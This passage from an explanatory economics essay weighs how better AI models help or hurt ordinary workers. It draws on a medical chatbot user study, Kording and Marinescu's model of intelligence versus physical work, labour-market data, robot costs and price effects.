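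The last two rows differ because people failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. In people's final answers, 39% of the conditions were correct, hardly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random. The weaker business owners in Kenya may have had the same difficulty.

A rough calculation shows which kind of improvement would help. The model could produce the answer in 95% of cases, about 72% of those answers came up in conversation, and participants kept about half of the answers that came up. Multiplying these three rates gives the 34%. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of them at a time, assuming the others stay the same.

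| Change | Participants naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| The model always knows the answer | 36% |
| The model always gets the facts it needs | 48% |
| Participants keep nine in ten of the right suggestions | 62% |
| The last two together | 85% |

More medical knowledge would have added about two percentage points. Exam questions test that knowledge, but in several of the cases a model scored over 80% on questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. A model would have helped far more by questioning people as a doctor does and then saying plainly which explanation was most likely. Exams don't measure this capability, and even conversations between two models test it poorly. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and the cases it did well on weren't the ones people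 did well on.

Better judgement could help more with deciding what to do, because the models often chose wrongly even when they had all the facts. Someone with a bad headache mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital, so a model that was right 90% of the time instead of 56% could help a great deal, if people told it enough and followed its advice.

All three models date from 2024. Later models have more knowledge and may also generate better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher test scores will mean better results for real users. Their participants weren't ill and may have tried less hard than a worried parent would, but they had a written list of symptoms, while a real patient has to notice them first. The assistant in the Nairobi clinics avoided much of this problem because it used notes that a trained clinician had already made.

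### Which needs reward a better model

Weaker models could already do many of the things people ask for most often. A more intelligent model can improve little on a recipe for leftover chicken, a film suggestion for the evening, a polite letter to a school or an explanation of fractions, as with Noah Smith's choice of lunch. If the answer is poor, the person can usually tell, and wastes a few minutes or a dinner.

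A better model helps most when a mistake could do serious harm and the user can't spot it. Many health and legal questions are like this. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice may find out only after losing the case. To help, a model has to use the correct local rules, check with the tenant when the notice arrived, and identify when the tenant needs a lawyer.

A more intelligent model helps more with some benefits claims than others. Suppose a family might qualify for $3,000 a year towards childcare, and applying takes an evening that they value at $60. Applying is worthwhile if their chance of success is above 2%, so even an unreliable model helps if it mentions the scheme and suggests applying. If it wrongly tells them they don't qualify, they could lose the $3,000. A better model would be more useful for a complicated appeal, or if it could identify from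 a question about school meals a benefit the family could claim but had never heard of.

Some repairs are also easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a tap has stopped dripping, so a weak model's suggestions are easy to test. But the roofer can't see inside a knocking boiler, and a bad repair could leak gas. A model that can tell from a recording and two photographs that the boiler only needs descaling might save her a visit from a heating engineer. It would also have to recognise the knock that means she should turn the boiler off and call one.

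Problems of this sort make up a small part of anyone's use because they come up far less often than everyday questions such as what to cook. Most of the roofer's messages would be about recipes and homework, which an older model could have handled, even if most of what she gained from a newer one came from a single question about a rash.

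## Effects through machines, wages and prices

A roofer who never uses an AI app can still gain or lose from better models. Better models may change how much she earns per hour and how many people compete with her for work. They may also control machines that take over part of her job, and make some of the things she buys cheaper and others more expensive.

### Intelligence work and physical work

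*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which requires a person or machine to be present. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court therefore count as physical work, although they require a lot of analysis.

Producing almost anything takes both kinds. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is 0.5 and intelligence work becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to physical work. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. With $I$ units of intelligence work and $P$ units of physical work, the economy's output is

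$$Y=\left[\tau P^{\rho}+(1-\tau)I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $\tau$ is the weight of physical work and the elasticity is $1/(1-\rho)$. Equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 give a version simple enough to work by hand:

$$Y=\frac{1}{0.5/I+0.5/P}$$

With one unit each of intelligence work and other work, output is 1. If other work stays at one unit, doubling intelligence work to 2 raises output to 1.33. Doubling it from 10 to 20 raises output only from 1.82 to 1.90, and output stays below 2 however much intelligence work is added. The fixed amount of other work also limits how much an app can help one roofer.

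This ceiling helps people who do physical work, though. Competing employers will pay a worker roughly what one more unit of her work adds to output, which economists call its marginal product. For physical work this is $0.5\,Y^2/P^2$, which rises from 0.5 to 1.65 as intelligence work increases to ten units. Over the same range, the marginal product of intelligence work falls from 0.5 to less than 0.02. If design, permits and sales all become cheap, a town can start more buildings, which creates more work for roofers.

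The people who used to do the designing and selling also need jobs. If they move into physical work and raise $P$ from 1 to 1.5, the marginal product of physical work falls from 1.65 to 1.51. The loss is small because this version of the model counts only finished physical work and assumes the newcomers have everything they need to do it. In the full model, they share equipment with the people already there. Marinescu told Penn Today that the effect is like having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

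Suppose physical work $P$ comes from workers $L$ and equipment $K$, again with an elasticity of 0.5, so that $P=1/(0.5/K+0.5/L)$. A physical worker's marginal product is then $0.25\,Y^2/L^2$.

| Intelligence work | Physical workers | Equipment | Output | Physical worker's pay (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.14 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.0 |
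| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.64 | 2.1 |

Pay stays above its starting level as long as output has grown by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers. Once there are two and a half times as many workers with the same equipment, the whole gain disappears. Doubling the equipment restores about half of it. Kording and Marinescu therefore suggest subsidising investment in things like construction, and think such a subsidy would be easier to target than a tax on AI.

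Such a large movement of workers would take a long time. By the paper's figures, manual occupations make up 44% of American employment. If a tenth of other workers moved into them, the number of manual workers would rise by about 13%. In the worked case, with ten units of intelligence work and no new equipment, manual workers' pay would then fall by an eighth but remain far above its starting level.

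### The paper's own results

In the full model, AI gradually takes over the tasks within intelligence work. Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity between intelligence and physical work at 0.6 and the weight of physical work at 0.20. With the amount of AI fixed, wages first rise as automation spreads, because output grows, then fall when most people have moved into physical work.

The rise and fall in wages is an illustration rather than a forecast, since the researchers chose the weight of 0.20 to produce it. With a weight of 0.35, wages rise throughout. The outcome depends just as much on the elasticity. Wages end up higher after full automation than before it began if the elasticity is 0.5, but much lower if it is 0.9.

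The fall in wages also depends on AI capacity not growing. Kording and Marinescu ran other simulations in which firms automate all intelligence tasks within five years while AI capacity keeps growing. When capacity doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. When it doubles every two years, they rise more slowly but don't fall. If capacity doubles every two years and the elasticity is 1.33, which means intelligence work can readily replace physical work, wages fall for a time and then grow without limit because physical work no longer constrains output.

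The worked case shows the same trade-off. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten units of intelligence work raise the marginal product of physical work to 1.65, and more units bring it closer to 2 without ever reaching it. With an elasticity of 2, ten units raise it to only 1.04, but it reaches 2 at 49 units and continues to rise as more are added.

So the outcome depends largely on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu took their value of 0.6 from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in American factories. They also point out that computers became vastly cheaper over several decades but added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. That is consistent with a low elasticity, but slow adoption could also explain it.

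A single figure for the whole economy also leaves out differences between jobs. Roofers are probably safer from digital substitutes than many people whose work is more personal, because nothing digital can replace a roof. A video call can sometimes replace a nurse's visit, and an online course can replace a teacher, though students did worse with remote teaching during the pandemic.

The model also treats all workers as identical and lets them change jobs at no cost, so everyone earns the same wage. In reality, manual occupations account for 44% of employment but only 30% of earnings, so the average manual worker earns about 55% as much as the average worker in other jobs. The model can show whether wages in general rise or fall, but not whether a roofer's pay catches up with a programmer's.

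### Where office workers are going

In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can't lower wages unless the share of people employed in intelligence work falls, so they treat a fall as a warning sign. (In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a popular version of the argument, they mistakenly give a rise as the sign.) In the paper, they interpret the evidence available in 2025 as showing that the share of workers in physical jobs was steady or even declining, which would mean that automation was still raising wages.

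Newer American figures point slightly the other way. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI. Employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that at firms using the payroll company ADP, employment grew by 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed in the year to July 2026. Even if this continues, wages need not fall, because in the model the share of people in intelligence work also shrinks during the phase when wages rise.

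The change is much larger among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used ADP data to compare workers aged 22 to 25 across occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, leaving a gap of 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and base pay had not yet changed much. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

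Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before people widely used generative AI, and national surveys show smaller differences. If AI did cause much of it, the first people to move into physical work may be those who never got an office job, rather than laid-off accountants.

Some of them may be moving into care work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows employment of home health aides rising, most of all among 22- to 25-year-olds. This rise could come from an ageing population that needs more carers or from a shortage of office jobs. Pay data would help distinguish these explanations, since extra demand tends to raise wages and extra applicants tend to lower them, but the dashboard tracks employment rather than pay. It also shows that movement into physical jobs is far from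 general. Over the past year, employment in the least exposed fifth of occupations fell by 3.6% among young women and grew by 1.1% among young men.

*Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes a marketing student who became a primary school teacher after watching ChatGPT do the tasks from his summer internship. The number of registered apprentices under 25 rose by 20% between 2022 and 2024, and one American programme that trains teachers received 30% more applications in 2026 than in 2025. But Yoder notes that researchers know little about how many people are retraining because of AI. Many of the new apprentices signed up when AI could do far less than it can now.

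Older workers don't move as freely as the model assumes. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) followed people in shrinking occupations with high exposure to AI. Those who changed occupation were 5.2 times as likely to enter another shrinking one as a growing one, and nearly 70% moved down or sideways. Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that since language models arrived, the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more for highly exposed workers than for others. Those who stayed in a job changed what they did there more often.

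If many office workers stay in their jobs or move to other declining office jobs, the roofer faces less competition than the model implies. Her trade also takes time to learn. Cleaning, delivery and basic care work need less training, so any crowding would probably happen there first.

### Pay and data centres

Pay in some trades is rising quickly, partly because technology companies need people to build data centres, the warehouses full of computers that run AI models. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an analysis by the consulting firm KPMG of pay in the 12 states with the most data-centre construction. Weekly pay there for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose by nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% across all industries nationwide.

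This comparison mixes the effect of being in those states with that of being in those trades. KPMG also compared electrical contractors across the country, which is more informative. In the first quarter of 2026, pay at contractors that work on offices, factories and data centres was 6.7% higher than a year earlier, compared with 2.6% at those that work on homes. The gap was the widest since at least 2000. Electricians can gain a good deal from AI without using it, but they may have to move from residential to commercial or industrial work to do so.

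Many seem to have made that choice. In the year to November 2026, specialist contractors working on homes cut 27,800 jobs, while those working on other buildings added 80,600. Ken Simonson, chief economist of a national contractors' association, doubts that data centres alone caused the slump in homebuilding and mainly blames high mortgage rates and house prices. Roofers who work on houses face the slump and gain little from the boom. Cleaners and carers also gain little from it.

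Goldman Sachs estimates that construction related to data centres has added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than general construction trends would suggest. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with the 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023. The two figures aren't comparable, because the layoff count excludes jobs that firms left unfilled and the construction figure depends on what Goldman considers normal growth.

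The building jobs are also temporary. According to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026), large data centres take thousands of people to build but often employ only dozens to a few hundred once they open. In Kording and Marinescu's model, abundant intelligence work makes physical work more valuable, and that effect could last. Here, physical work is more valuable because companies are hiring electricians to build the data centres that produce the intelligence. If the companies stop building, those electricians will have to look for work on other buildings, where they will compete with the electricians who stayed.

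These effects have not yet made the trades pay better than graduate work. Jesse Smith, who has worked in construction for more than 30 years, argues in *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?* (2026) that graduates still earn more. He recalls that the older tradesmen who trained him urged apprentices to go back to school.

### Machines that need no user

An app can save the roofer only part of her few hours of office work. A machine that can roof a building isn't limited to those hours, and nobody has to type a question into it or judge its answer. The same is true of a self-steering tractor or a driverless taxi. Better AI could therefore do far more in physical jobs through machines than through apps, but the people who do those jobs now may not benefit.

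A tool can be useful to an employer without being useful to a worker. The app in the Yokohama trial helped slower drivers find customers sooner. Driverless taxis, which already carry paying passengers in several American cities, could use the same predictions, but their owners would get the benefit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a taxi brings in $40 an hour, of which $22 pays the driver and $18 covers the car. Equipment that replaces the driver costs $10 an hour, so the owner saves $12. If the driver's next-best job pays $18, he loses $4 an hour. If competition then lowers fares to match the new costs, passengers get the $12 instead of the owner. The driver still loses $4 an hour, although he also pays less when he takes a taxi.

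Whether a machine helps a worker can depend more on who owns it than on what it does. A farmer with a self-steering tractor can spend the day mending fences and keep the whole harvest, but the same tractor could put a hired driver out of work. A roofer who owns her firm might buy a robot that carries shingles, which would spare her knees and let her finish more roofs with a smaller crew. The labourer who used to carry the shingles would lose a wage and a way of learning the trade.

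Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) links robots to job losses and lower wages, and argues that they also reduce workers' chances of moving up to better-paid jobs later. This loss of mobility may last longer than the other losses, and a study of what the remaining workers earn this year would not measure it.

Whether robots spread into trades like roofing depends on what they cost. Kording and Marinescu assume that replacing people in physical work will stay unprofitable, because robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI. They put the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, at more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure appears to be a forecast, since its source dates from 2021. These figures imply that the price of a robot halves about every 13 years, while the price of getting AI to do a given task has been halving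 about every six months. At those rates, five years would make the AI task about a thousand times cheaper and the robot about a quarter cheaper.

But a firm cares about the cost of a finished job, which also depends on how well the robot works. Suppose a robot lasts 10,000 working hours and costs $3 an hour to run. The table shows the cost of having the robot do as much work as a person does in an hour.

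| Robot's speed compared with a person | Robot costs $100,000 | Robot costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as fast | $52 | $20 |
| Half as fast | $26 | $10 |
| Equally fast | $13 | $5 |

If a labourer costs the firm $30 an hour, the expensive robot is a waste of money at a quarter of his speed but a bargain at half. Better AI could make the robot that much faster without changing its price. A commenter on Kording's article *Intelligence saturation* raised this objection, suggesting that robots today lack intelligence more than they lack good hardware. If so, AI progress could quickly move robots down the rows of the table, and the slow fall in robot prices, which only affects the columns, would do little to protect workers.

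Roofing also involves physical difficulties that intelligence can't remove. The robot has to get onto the roof, keep its footing on a steep slope and work in the rain without damaging the shingles, and every building is different. It could cost far more than a stationary factory robot.

A shortage of physical labour also gives firms a reason to automate it, because they save more by replacing a labourer as his pay rises. A slow robot that costs $52 an hour becomes worthwhile once he costs $55. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises research suggesting that workers on bottleneck tasks face the highest risk of automation for this reason. Once a robot can do the same work, its cost also limits the wage he can ask for.

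In the earlier worked case, pay falls back to its starting level whether the extra 1.5 units of physical labour come from former office workers or from robots. With robots, their owners collect what the former office workers would have earned. Machines that help people instead of replacing them raise pay, roughly doubling it in the table's last row. The same hoist may replace a labourer and help a roofer.

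Kording and Marinescu accept that robots could take over much physical work. In that case, they suggest dividing the economy in their model into work that machines can profitably do and work that they can't. The same reasoning would then apply to the work left to humans. If none were left, wages would fall to zero, which they consider unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so. But changing the model's categories wouldn't help a roofer whose work machines could profitably do.

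### Cheaper advice and dearer care

Another reader of Kording's article complained that the argument leaves out prices. If AI takes over an industry because it is cheaper, the industry's customers should pay less, so what matters is how much people can buy with their wages.

How far a price can fall depends on how much of it pays for intelligence work. Suppose AI makes this part free while everything else, mainly on-site labour, becomes 10% more expensive. The cost shares below are invented, and each service initially costs $100.

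| Service | Share of cost that is intelligence work | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a simple will | 90% | $11 |
| Visit to a doctor | 40% | $66 |
| Roof repair | 10% | $99 |
| Home care | 5% | $104.50 |

The price of home care rises only slightly in dollars, but relative to the price of wills it becomes nine and a half times as high. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect among musicians in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories have become far more productive. Concert halls still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods.

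Baumol's effect depends on other employers bidding up wages. If AI makes office workers more productive and firms want more of them, home-care agencies will have to pay more to keep their staff. If it puts office workers out of work and they apply to the agencies, pay and prices in home care may both stay low. Higher pay for carers therefore means higher prices for clients, at least until equipment or better organisation lets each carer look after more people without neglecting any of them.

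The most direct way for households to get cheaper legal, medical and administrative help is to use a chatbot themselves. People who would once have paid for an answer about a lease, or gone without one, can now get it free. Official price statistics may not record this, since they are based on what providers charge. They could even make such help look more expensive. If a lawyer has five clients with simple questions at $200 each and five with difficult cases at $1,000 each, her average bill is $600. When the simple questions go to a chatbot, her average bill rises to $1,000, although she has not changed her prices.

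A free answer saves money only if it is good enough to replace the paid one. In the British medical trial, people with a chatbot chose no better course of action than people without one. Professionals could use AI to provide the same service at lower cost, but they may have little reason to cut their fees. Where the law allows only a doctor to prescribe or only a lawyer to appear in court, few competitors can undercut them. Professionals may also use the time they save to do the job better, as in the Nairobi clinics, where the measured benefit was fewer errors. Patients benefit from fewer errors even if they pay the same.

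There is more evidence that physical work is becoming more expensive. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) report in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* that competition for skilled trades is raising costs for homes and other businesses. Osmonbekov cites a survey in which an average of 47% of American homebuilders reported shortages across nine trades in September 2026, up from 42% in April 2025.

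KPMG cites a precedent from 2008 to 2013, when immigration enforcement reduced the construction workforce in some counties. Within three years, new homes of the same quality cost 12% to 17% more there, but builders' wages didn't rise. This shows that buyers can pay more for scarce labour without the remaining workers earning more, though data centres may draw away fewer workers than enforcement did.

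Kording and Marinescu suggest taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services while automation is under way, to maintain demand for workers in physical jobs. Such a tax would protect a visiting nurse's wages partly by making video appointments more expensive. The roofer might welcome the principle because her own work has to be done in person, but she would pay the tax whenever she consulted a doctor from home.

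These price changes will affect households differently. Suppose a retired man on a fixed pension spends half his income on home care and 2% on services that AI makes half as expensive. If the price of home care rises by 4.5% and nothing else changes, his living costs rise by about 1.3%. A roofer who divides her spending the same way, perhaps because she pays for her mother's care, and whose pay rises by 10% would be nearly 9% better off. The retired man could still be better off if cheap legal help won him a benefits appeal that he couldn't otherwise have afforded to bring.
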